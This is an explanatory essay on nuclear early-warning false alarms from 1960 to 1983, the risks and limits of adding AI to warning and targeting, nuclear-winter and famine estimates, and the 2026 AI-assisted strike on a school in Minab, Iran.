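|---|---|---|---|
| October 1960, Greenland | A computer took radar echoes from the moon for missiles | Officers doubted the report, and no missiles arrived | Minutes; accounts differ |
| November 1979, NORAD | Simulated attack data appeared on the live warning displays | Satellites and radars showed no launches | About 6 minutes |
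| 3 June 1980, NORAD | A faulty chip inserted 2s into a count of missiles | The sensors showed nothing, and the counts made no sense | Doubts from the start; 33 minutes to end the alert |
| September 1983, Soviet Union | Satellites took sunlight on clouds for missile exhaust | An officer judged the report false; radars later showed nothing | About 5 minutes to the officer's judgement |

The Greenland radar, which was new in 1960, had detected a real object, the moon. Its designers had not allowed for echoes from about 380,000 kilometres away. By most accounts, the officers doubted that an attack was under way partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York that day. Engineers can easily correct an error like this once they have seen it, but it is hard to foresee.

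In 1979, NORAD's displays falsely showed a mass attack. Ten fighters took off, and the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war took off without him. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, because software for testing NORAD's computers had somehow sent its simulated attack to the regular displays. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure and that a person, a computer or both might have caused it. NORAD then built a test centre away from the live system, which was sensible even though nobody had fully explained the failure.

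Robert Gates, a former CIA director, tells a well-known story about this alarm in his memoirs. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser, received a call at three in the morning about 250 Soviet missiles, then a second call raising the number to 2,200. One minute before he meant to wake the president, he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates these calls to November 1979, but that date is doubtful. Most accounts put the November alarm in the middle of the morning, while the alarm of 3 June 1980 began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington and showed 200 missiles and later 2,020.

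The June alarm is the best documented of the four. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check the lines. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The faulty chip changed some of the zeros to 2s. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, gives the sequence of events. The Strategic Air Command's screen showed two missiles, then 200. In less than two minutes its crews had orders to go to their aircraft and start the engines. After six minutes the screen showed 2,020 missiles. After twelve, the Pentagon's screen showed 200, then 220 more that had supposedly already landed.

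The duty officers suspected a false alarm from the beginning because the same display boards showed no signals from the satellites or radars, but the precautions continued. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat. The bomber alert lasted 33 minutes, longer than a Soviet missile would have needed to arrive.

Engineers changed the software to catch the error if it recurred. On 6 June it did recur, the change failed to catch it, and the bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD then switched to a backup computer. Later it changed the test messages so they no longer looked like attack warnings, and added a screen showing its staff what they were sending out. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a review by Congress's auditors, judged the 1979 and June 1980 failures preventable.

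Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people had correctly recognized the machines' error. This seems right for a quiet night in June, but the political scientist Scott Sagan, cited by the National Security Archive, argues that the same fault could have been far more dangerous during a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. The evidence was also unusually easy for the officers to interpret, since the sensors showed nothing and the numbers were absurd.

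On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for the Soviet warning satellites when the computer reported one American missile, and then four more. Ground radars couldn't yet detect missiles at that distance, so he had little other evidence. Petrov reasoned that the United States would hardly start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he distrusted the new satellites. He told his superiors that the alarm was false, though he later put the odds at about even. No official Soviet review is public, and most of what people know about the incident comes from Petrov's own interviews.

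### How often an alarm would be real

Suppose the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million, and the warning system never misses one. The system also raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. Over ten million days, it would detect ten real attacks on average and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 1 percent of its alarms would be real.

In symbols, if *p* is the daily chance of an attack, *d* the chance that the system detects it, and *f* the chance of a false alarm on a day without an attack, the chance that an alarm is genuine is

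*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

| Daily chance of attack | Days with a false alarm | Chance that an alarm is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50% |

Even if an AI system cut false alarms tenfold, ten out of eleven alarms would still be false. Reducing missed attacks alone, from 10 percent to 1 percent, would raise the chance that an alarm was genuine only from 0.89 to 0.98 percent. For 99 percent of alarms to be genuine, the system could raise only one false alarm in about 270,000 years. To show this with 95 percent confidence, testers would need about 800,000 years without a false alarm.

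The last two rows represent a crisis, in which an attack is a thousand times more likely. The same alarm is now probably real, unless the crisis also makes false alarms more common. It might well do so, because armies move missiles and sensors record things they seldom record in peacetime. No sensor measures *p*, so somebody has to estimate it from politics, and that estimate matters as much as the quality of the detector.

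False alarms were much more frequent in 1979 and 1980 than one in 10,000 days, at least at the lower levels. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 missile display conferences about possible threats in eighteen months, or roughly one every four days. Four alarms went on to a threat assessment conference, including one raised when the Soviet navy fired four missiles in an exercise and one seemed to be heading for the United States. At a rate of four threat assessment conferences every eighteen months, and with a one-in-a-million daily chance of attack, about one such conference in 7,000 would concern a real attack. The safeguard was that each level dismissed most of the alarms it received from the level below.

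### What AI could improve

AI could do some of this sorting faster and better. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) summarise the hopeful view that earlier and more accurate detection would give leaders time to think. For example, a system that ruled out a false alarm in two minutes instead of ten would give them eight more minutes. In CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024), the defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp expect better warning to reduce nuclear risk if militaries use AI properly.

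According to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans in 2026 for technology that would combine data from satellites, radars and other intelligence to find connections that analysts might miss. In 2024, the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. Agahi also describes how AI could compare the heat of a suspected launch with recordings of known missiles, or recognise a failing sensor by its unusual readings.

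Some of the historical false alarms would have been easy for such tools to detect. A program that compared NORAD's outgoing messages with the sensor data would have caught the 1980 error at once, even without AI. A classifier trained on many images of sunlit clouds might have rejected the 1983 detections. These examples make the technology look slightly better than it is, since engineers can now train for moonrise and cloud glare because both have already caused false alarms.

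Sensors have recorded many test launches and a huge number of harmless events, but never a mass nuclear attack. In the eighteen months that the senators studied, 3,703 routine conferences dealt with harmless events or changes to the sensors. Developers have to simulate an attack to train a classifier, which then learns their assumptions about what an enemy would do. They cannot fill the gap with peacetime data. Messmer regards the difference between peacetime and crisis data as one of the main obstacles to using AI safely in nuclear decisions. A classifier that is excellent at recognising one missile on a test range may still have no sound basis for judging whether fifty unusual signals in a tense week are an attack.

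Outsiders cannot easily tell how far AI has already entered nuclear systems. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, say that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, though work on protecting nuclear communications from hackers continues. But Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that the Pentagon's 2022 strategy for a joint, AI-supported command network lists integrating nuclear command and control as one of its five lines of effort.

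### Trust, opacity and haste

Automation bias is the tendency to defer too much to a computer's conclusions. It matters in nuclear early warning because the risk of a mistaken war depends on both how often false alarms occur and how likely leaders are to act on them. Suppose a false alarm occurs on one day in 10,000, and leaders would launch in response to one in 1,000 of them. The daily risk of a mistaken war is then one in 10 million. If AI cuts false alarms tenfold, but leaders trust it so much that they would launch after one in 50, the risk doubles to one in 5 million.

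These invented numbers illustrate a real trade-off. In 1980 Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead officers to ignore a real one. A system with very few false alarms would solve that problem, but it would also give its operators little practice in doubting its warnings.

Misplaced trust in a warning system is harder to correct when the system is opaque. In June 1980, officers could see that the missile counts were nonsense. A neural network may give officers only a conclusion and a confidence level, without any such sign of error. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) warns that automation is often brittle, meaning it works well in familiar conditions but fails in new ones. The paper also expects automation to bring many benefits to nuclear operations, including more time for decisions. Leaders may not get this extra time if their opponents also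 use AI to act faster.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, argues that human control may mean little if AI shortens decision time so much that people have to rely on AI to keep up. The organisation wants every nuclear power to hold regular independent reviews of how its systems, including AI, could fail. Such reviews could find an untested connection or a missing check, but could not produce the missing attack data.

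The psychologist Paul Slovic and the security scholar Herbert Lin raise a problem that accurate AI would not solve. Their article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026), describes a survey of nearly 3,000 American adults about an imagined war with Iran. Support for a nuclear strike that would end the war was 31.6 percent among people who read that it was expected to kill 100,000 civilians, and 27.6 percent among those who read that it was expected to kill 2 million. When respondents saw both options together, support for the deadlier strike fell to 5.1 percent, but the share choosing either strike rose to 40 percent.

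The result shows how much the arrangement of correct information can change a decision, although the survey respondents were not presidents facing incoming missiles. An AI that only prepares a list of options for a leader could have the same effect. It could also supply false information, as in a 2026 US intelligence report about a Chinese ship.

### Would a machine have believed the 1983 alarm?

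Bläsius and Siekmann claim that a machine in Petrov's position would have classified the alarm as real. The Soviet computer had already classified the bright spots as missiles, and another classifier with only the same satellite data might easily have done the same.

A machine that also took into account how rare attacks are could have reached Petrov's conclusion. The earlier figures were one attack in a million days and one false alarm in 10,000 days. If only one real attack in 100 began with as few as five missiles, but half of all false alarms looked like that, the chance that a five-missile alarm was real would be about one in 5,000. Petrov's argument is easy to write into a program, and today's language models could probably repeat it because their training data includes many texts about the incident.

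But the answer depends on numbers that someone has to choose beforehand. Three weeks earlier, Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner, and relations with Washington were very bad. If the program's designers had set the daily chance of attack at one in 1,000, the same calculation would give 17 percent, which a general might find alarming enough to act on. An enemy who knew the rule about five missiles could also begin an attack with five.

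So the claim is too strong for machines in general. It is plausible for the kind a military would most likely have built, which classifies sensor data but cannot detect when the sensors are wrong. The claim also compares a hypothetical machine with a single person who happened to be right. Another officer on the same shift might have reported the alarm as real, and nobody knows how many would have.

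Lin similarly argues that in 1979 an AI that combined all the sensor data would "almost certainly" have taken the alarm for a real attack, because a realistic training exercise contains all the data that a real attack would produce. This depends on where the AI gets its data. The simulated attack entered at NORAD's computers, while the satellites and radars showed nothing. An AI that relied on NORAD's processed data would have made the mistake Lin describes, but one with its own connection to each sensor would have had the evidence that stopped the alarm. Merging every source into one assessment can remove this protection if the people who receive the assessment no longer see the sources.

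### What governments have promised

Lin describes promises by several nuclear powers to keep humans in control. In 2022, the United States said it would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain promised human political control of its weapons at all times, and France joined the two countries in a similar statement. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, and not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Messmer suggests extending that agreement to all nuclear-armed states.

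Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. "SI", for "super intelligence", is the US administration's name for AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

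All these promises forbid a machine from making the final decision, but they cover machine advice much less fully. Lin describes a fully automated chain that starts with raw sensor data and ends with a confident recommendation to the national leader. The chain satisfies the usual wording because the leader still decides, even though the leader has no information except what the AI provides. Unlike the others, the American promise and the joint statement with Britain and France also cover actions that *inform* a decision, but they don't specify whether the human must be able to check the sensor data or only has to be present.

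Lin also considers any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command impossible to verify. Satellites can photograph a missile silo, but inspectors can't tell what a computer does without seeing the code it is running, and a government could easily disguise that code. Whether a government keeps a promise about AI advice therefore depends mostly on its own interest in doing so.

That interest is not guaranteed. Schwartz and Horowitz asked British members of parliament and members of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was threatening nuclear war if NATO intervened. In some versions, a computer would carry out the threat automatically. The experiments gave some evidence, which they call somewhat inconsistent, that automated threats were more credible or more effective. A government might therefore choose to give up control. Not everyone who favours a larger role for AI wants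 this. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, would use AI to help the US military understand how a conflict might escalate, but thinks that reducing human involvement in launch decisions would probably do more harm than good.

### When waiting is safe

Waiting is a safe state when an alarm is false, because no missiles arrive and everybody knows this within about half an hour. If the alarm is real, waiting does not remove the danger, and the attack may destroy silos, command posts and perhaps the government.

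Launching would not stop the incoming warheads, however, so it would not save the people under them. The harm from waiting during a real attack is only the additional loss, mainly of weapons and of the ability to command them. If *W* is that harm, *L* is the harm from launching at an innocent country, and *q* is the chance that the alarm is genuine, then launching does less expected harm than waiting only if *qW* is greater than (1 − *q*)*L*. With *q* at 1 percent, waiting during a real attack would have to do more than 99 times as much harm as starting a nuclear war by mistake. Even with *q* at 91 percent, it would have to do about a tenth as much.

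Supporters of launch on warning can answer that the calculation leaves out deterrence. An enemy that expects a country to wait may be more tempted to strike first. This objection is serious for a country whose weapons and leaders would not survive a first strike, but much weaker for one with missiles on hidden submarines.

The Soviet Union took another approach with a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Once someone switched it on, it would pass the authority to launch to officers in a protected bunker if it detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and found no working link to the leadership. A leader who trusted it had less reason to launch on a doubtful warning, because retaliation no longer depended on the leader's survival. But the decision to launch would then depend on a few officers and a set of sensors in extreme conditions.

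AI used outside the warning system could also make it more dangerous for a country to wait before launching. Lin points out that submarines survive because they are small and the oceans are large, and that AI combined with better sensors might help an enemy find them. A country that feared this would have more reason to launch on warning, even if its own alarms had become more accurate.

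## What a nuclear war started by mistake would do

When a country launches its missiles on a false alarm, the other side's sensors detect a real attack, and its leaders have all the evidence that the first country lacked. If they fire back before the warheads land, the first country's sensors detect a real attack too, and its officers may take this as proof that they were right. The first country's leaders could call to explain the mistake, but the leader who receives the call has minutes to decide whether to believe an enemy whose missiles are already in flight.

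Bläsius and Siekmann expect a massive response, though it need not use a country's whole arsenal. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a US National Academies review that Congress ordered, assumes that a country would use about half its stockpile and keep the rest to deter others. Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, and the smaller ones have 400, 150 and one.

Estimates of direct deaths depend mostly on how many warheads hit cities. In 2019, researchers at Princeton University simulated a war between Russia and NATO in which each side attacked the other's forces and then its 30 largest cities. They estimated about 34 million deaths in the first few hours. The usual estimate for 4,400 warheads hitting cities in seven countries is 360 million deaths. A limited war between India and Pakistan, with a hundred roughly Hiroshima-sized bombs, would kill about 27 million people.

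### From burning cities to famine

In most estimates, far more people die of hunger after a nuclear war than from the explosions, many of them thousands of kilometres from the nearest one. The flash of a nuclear explosion ignites flammable material within several kilometres, and the blast starts more fires by breaking gas pipes and stoves. These fires may merge into a firestorm, a single huge fire that draws in air from all sides and sends smoke up ten kilometres or more.

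The soot (black carbon) in that smoke absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it. The warm air rises and carries the soot into the stratosphere, above the weather. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but no rain falls in the stratosphere, so the soot can stay there for years and spread around the world. Less sunlight reaches the ground, so the land cools, less water evaporates and rainfall declines. Crops ripen more slowly, and in many places the growing season becomes too short for them.

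The climate scientist Lili Xia and nine colleagues estimated the resulting famine in the journal *Nature Food* in 2022. They ran a climate model with six amounts of soot, then used the results in one model of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat and another of ocean fisheries. With 5 million tonnes of soot, farmland cooled by up to 1.5 °C, and the four crops produced 7 percent fewer calories over the first five years. With 150 million tonnes, farmland cooled by up to 14.8 °C, and production fell by about 90 percent in the third and fourth years.

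| War | Warheads on cities | Soot | Direct deaths | People without food at the end of year two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 Tg | 27 million | 255 million |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 Tg | 52 million | 926 million |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 50 kilotons | 27 Tg | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 Tg | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
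| India–Pakistan | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 Tg | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and allies–Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 Tg | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

For the last column, Xia and colleagues assumed that stored food runs out in the first year, that all international food trade stops, and that half of the grain now fed to livestock goes to people instead. They also assumed that each country gives as many people as possible 1,911 kilocalories a day, and that everyone else gets nothing and starves. They used the world population of 2010, about 6.7 billion.

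The trade assumption strongly affects the estimated tolls of the smaller wars. By the same method, stopping all food trade in 2010, with normal harvests and no war, would have left about 5 percent of people, nearly 350 million, without food. That is more than the toll for the 5 Tg war, a scenario which assumes that people also eat some of the animal feed. If countries shared food evenly, there would be enough for everyone at 5 Tg, and even at 47 Tg if people also ate all the crops now fed to animals and wasted no food at home. At 150 Tg, sharing could not prevent mass starvation, because the world's food supply would fall by more than three quarters.

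Xia and colleagues left out some things that would make the famine worse, including shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive fallout and stronger ultraviolet light. They also left out things that would help, such as hardier crops, greenhouses and foods that need little sunlight.

Their best-known figures, 2 billion and 5 billion deaths, come from the larger wars in the table and are closer to a bad case than to a central estimate. India and Pakistan together have roughly 350 warheads, most of them probably smaller than 100 kilotons. The 4,400 warheads in the last row are more than twice the number in the National Academies' largest scenario.

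### How much soot would reach the stratosphere

The amount of soot in the stratosphere is the product of four quantities:

soot = area burned × fuel per unit of area × share of the fuel that becomes soot × share of the soot that rises high enough.

Suppose fires burn 1,300 square kilometres of city with 200 kilograms of fuel per square metre, and 2 percent of that fuel becomes soot. The fires would produce 5.2 Tg of soot. If 80 percent of it reached the stratosphere and stayed there, the stratosphere would hold 4.2 Tg, close to Xia's smallest case. If only 5 percent did, it would hold 0.26 Tg, and the effect on harvests would probably be small.

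The main dispute is about how much soot the fires would send high into the atmosphere. *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner et al., 2018), a study from Los Alamos, a US laboratory that designs nuclear weapons, simulated a hundred-bomb war between India and Pakistan. The simulated fires produced about 3.7 Tg (million tonnes) of soot, but the vast majority stayed below about 12 kilometres, where weather soon removed it. The effects on global temperature were small and lasted no more than five years, and no simulation produced a nuclear winter. But when the Los Alamos team put 5 Tg directly into the upper troposphere, just below the stratosphere, the climate changed much as it had in earlier studies. The two sides therefore largely agree about what the soot would do once it was high enough.

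Alan Robock, a co-author of Xia's study, and his colleagues replied that the Los Alamos team had assumed too little fuel and too much wind, had simulated too short a time, and had ignored the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses in a smoke cloud. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.* (2019), the Los Alamos team answered with simulations of other fuel loads. They said their winds were below the level that prevents a firestorm, and that most soot able to rise so high would do so early. They conceded that their simulations had not produced a firestorm, but argued that one was unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities built mainly of concrete. They also agreed that condensation needed more research. Condensation could change the result in either direction, since it lifts the smoke higher but also makes rain that washes soot out.

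*Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman et al., 2020) simulated the same war separately and got a result between the two. According to ZME Science, it found that fires in dense city centres would cool the world by 1 to 1.5 °C, while fires in suburbs would have little or no effect. The amount of fuel on the ground therefore seems to explain much of the disagreement.

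In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025), the historian Ross instead attributes the disagreement to scientists' employers. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly found severe cooling, while those at weapons laboratories have mostly doubted it. Ross argues that the laboratories benefit from an aggressive nuclear strategy, which nuclear winter would make self-defeating. His argument is a good reason to want independent checks, but it is not evidence of how high the smoke would rise. The Los Alamos result covers only a hundred small warheads, so it also does not establish what thousands of larger ones would do.

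The National Academies committee did not choose between the two sides, did no modelling of its own, and gave no death toll. It judged that scientists understand the climate relatively well, but know much less about how the weapons would be used, how cities would burn, and how ecosystems and societies would respond. It concluded that these uncertainties add up from one step to the next, so no one can precisely predict the effects of any particular war. It recommended that research groups run their models on the same scenarios and compare the results.

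*Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war* (Cheung, Kushner and colleagues, 2025) simulated the release of 12 to 24 Tg of soot over the United States and Russia, using a Canadian climate model that nobody had used for this purpose before. More than two thirds of the soot disappeared within a year, and in the cases with less soot the world briefly warmed in the first summer. The rest of the soot lasted much longer. Doubling the release from 12 to 24 Tg more than tripled the average global cooling in years six to fifteen, from about 0.2 °C to about 0.6 °C. The model represents the stratosphere only coarsely, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

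The United Nations has not yet reached a conclusion about the effects of nuclear war. In December 2024, the General Assembly created a scientific panel to study them, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. The panel's chair, Ana María Cetto, said in April 2026 that its study would appear in 2027, according to Pugwash's *NPT side event "Effects of a Nuclear War"* (2026). It will be the first UN study of its kind since 1988.

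A famine could begin even if the soot caused little cooling. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited exchange could make food prices soar and water and power systems fail far from the explosions.

### The yearly chance of an accidental nuclear war

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, estimated how likely the United States or Russia is to launch in response to a false alarm. They used a fault tree and worked roughly as follows:

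1. They took the rate of false alarms from American records for 1977 to 1983. NORAD held between 43 and 255 missile display conferences a year, and either none or two threat assessment conferences. They assumed that the Russian system was similar.
2. They estimated how often a false alarm would reach the level at which leaders consider launching. In a crisis, they assumed that a minor alarm could get that far if nobody explained it in time.
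3. They set the most likely chance of a crisis at 2 percent a year, since the Cuban Missile Crisis was arguably the only one in 50 years. A crisis would last 13 to 30 days.
4. They estimated the chance that leaders facing such an alarm would launch.
5. They multiplied the figures along each path to a launch and added up the paths, including one in which a terrorist nuclear attack looks like an attack by the other country. They repeated this 10,000 times with values drawn from plausible ranges.

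The second step depends heavily on time. Barrett and colleagues calculate the chance that an alarm is still unexplained when leaders must decide as e^(−*w*/*y*), where *w* is the number of minutes leaders have and *y* is the average number of minutes officers need to explain an alarm. If officers need two minutes on average, 0.7 percent of alarms remain unexplained after ten minutes and 8 percent after five.

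If leaders might launch in calm periods as well as in crises, the median estimate of the chance of a nuclear war started by mistake is 0.9 percent a year and the mean is 2 percent, with a 90 percent range of 0.02 to 7 percent. If leaders would launch only in a crisis, the median is 0.3 percent, the mean is 1 percent, and the range is 0.001 to 5 percent. Over a century at a constant rate, 0.02 percent a year gives a 2 percent chance of war, and 7 percent a year makes war almost certain.

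The range is so wide mainly because the most important events have hardly ever happened. Barrett and colleagues knew of one case in which a leader explicitly considered a nuclear response to a false alarm. It occurred in 1995, when Russian radar detected a Norwegian research rocket, and Russia did not launch. To estimate probabilities from such records, they first treated every value between 0 and 100 percent as equally likely, then updated on the evidence. With one decision and no launch, this method gives an average launch probability of 33 percent and a 90 percent range from about 3 to 78 percent. The result depends largely on the starting assumption. Narrowing the range would require more such decisions, each of which would risk a war.

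The absence of nuclear war is only a weak check on the estimated risk, because 37 years without one, from 1975 to 2012, rule out only a constant risk above 8 percent a year, with 95 percent confidence. The false alarm data were about 30 years old when the paper appeared, and the estimated chance of a crisis is based largely on the Cold War.

The model is probably more useful for comparing precautions. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time and the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent. But it is a poor guide to the value of better sensors. Halving the rate of false alarms does not halve the estimated risk, partly because fewer past alarms also provide less evidence that officers reliably dismiss them.

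### What could recover

The atmosphere would recover, but estimates differ on how quickly. *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (Mills and colleagues, 2014) calculated that soot in the stratosphere would take 8.7 years to fall to about 37 percent of its initial amount. Cheung and colleagues got about three and a half years for soot that had risen high enough. In Xia's simulations, the cooling lasted more than ten years. The National Academies warn that the oceans, which warm and cool slowly, could remain colder for decades after the smoke had gone.

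The ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light, would also need years to recover. Mills and colleagues found that a war producing 5 Tg of soot would destroy 20 to 50 percent of the ozone over populated areas. In earlier simulations of a 150 Tg war, the worst global loss was about 75 percent, according to *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026). *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer* (Le Page, 2026) reports simulations in which a war between those two countries did as much damage to the ozone layer as a larger one between the United States and Russia.

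Harvests could recover as sunlight returned, but only if farmers still had seed, fuel, fertiliser and working roads. In Xia's simulations, severe losses continued for more than five years. Hiroshima's population passed its pre-war level in the late 1950s, but the city could draw on the rest of Japan. After a full nuclear exchange, many cities would need rebuilding at once, and the countries that might have helped could be starving. Ten or twenty years is therefore an optimistic estimate for rebuilding these cities, and nobody has a good basis for a more exact one.

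Some losses would remain after the temperature returned to normal. The deaths and any extinctions would be permanent, and a government or legal system might also disappear for good, even if people later built another in the same place.

### Could it kill everyone?

Bläsius and Siekmann call human extinction possible, and some nuclear winter researchers come close to agreeing. Brian Toon, another co-author of Xia's study, suggests in *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the summary of a lecture at Stanford, that deaths from environmental change and social collapse could approach the world's population. He compares the mechanism to the asteroid impact 66 million years ago, which wiped out about 75 percent of known species. Masao Tomonaga, a survivor of the Nagasaki bombing and deputy chair of the UN panel, said in 2025 that nuclear war "would annihilate the human race", The Nation (Thailand)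 reported. He was speaking at the panel's first meeting, before it had studied the question.

The published famine estimates do not go that far. In Xia's worst case, about 1.4 billion people still have food at the end of the second year, without international trade. Harvests then get worse, but even a tenth of normal production could feed several hundred million people. Australia's wheat holds up well in the simulations, and New Zealand suffers less than most countries, though both would probably receive many refugees. The asteroid comparison is also weaker than it sounds. Some simulations of that impact use about a hundred times as much soot as the 150 Tg case, and many small animals survived the actual impact.

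The case for extinction therefore depends on effects these models leave out, such as disease, ultraviolet light, the loss of machinery and fighting over food. These could kill many of the people who survived the first famine. To cause extinction, they would have to do so on every continent and on remote islands, and keep the remaining groups from raising children for generations. No study discussed here shows this happening, although none rules it out. If 99.9 percent of people died, about 8 million would remain, more than the world's population for most of human history. On the present evidence, a full nuclear war could plausibly kill billions of people but would probably not kill everyone.

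## Two AI-assisted military errors of 2026

No AI error has started a war between nuclear powers. But in the first half of 2026, the US military twice acted on false intelligence that had gone through AI tools. In the first case, a missile strike on a primary school in Iran killed more than 150 people. In the second, armed Americans nearly boarded a Chinese ship. People gave the orders both times, so requiring a human to make the final decision would not have prevented either error.

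### From an old record to a missile

The Shajarah Tayyebeh school stood in Minab, in southern Iran, less than a hundred yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The school building had once been inside the base. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, cites Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, in which a wall separating the two first appears between 2013 and 2016. An image from 2018 also showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school had its own website.

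US intelligence databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. One analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not linked to the main military intelligence database. According to The Decoder, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, investigators identified the missed note and the unconnected systems as the two central failures.

Another check should have caught the mistake. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that intelligence officers who work from older target data are expected to verify it with imagery or other data from a separate agency. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies the target data, had historically paid less attention to Iran's navy than to its missiles.

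The military planned its strikes with the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir built under a $1.3 billion contract. According to Air Force Times, Maven puts satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals on one screen, classifies targets and recommends weapons. Officers can plan a strike by clicking and dragging, and finish in minutes what used to take hours or days. Such software also needs far fewer people. A 2024 Georgetown University investigation, cited by Newcastle University (2026), found that one US Army corps had used AI to cut an intelligence team from 2,000 people to 20.

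American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or about one every minute and a half, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a September Bloomberg investigation. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the Minab site as a target. The databases already classed the site as military, so the recommendation probably passed on an existing mistake.

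People still had to approve the target. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes alerts about old data inside the Pentagon's target-development platform. Three sources told CNN that senior officials had received messages saying the intelligence was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". According to Consortium News' *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026), two of these sources said that commanders ignored the warnings out of "expediency", because they did not want to delay the target lists.

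A specialist in civilian harm might also have objected, but no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had drastically reduced the Pentagon office Congress created to prevent accidental strikes on civilians. At Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, the team had shrunk from ten people to one. On the morning of 28 February 2026, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds.

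### How firm the evidence is

A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to KEYT, a television station that carries CNN's reporting. Erfan writes that the UN also considers the strike likely to meet the legal definition of a war crime.

A mistaken attack can be unlawful if the attackers did not take proper precautions. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that the failure at Minab was obvious enough, and its result foreseeable enough, that the planners could hardly deny having accepted the risk to civilians. This argument does not depend on whether software was involved.

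The US military has investigated the strike separately but has not published the result. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) described the preliminary finding in March that the United States had carried out the attack. Central Command received the investigators' findings in April but took more time because the failures went back years. Its chief told Congress in May that the full investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings in July, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report from October that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the document until after the elections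 of 3 November. By early December there was still no sign of its release.

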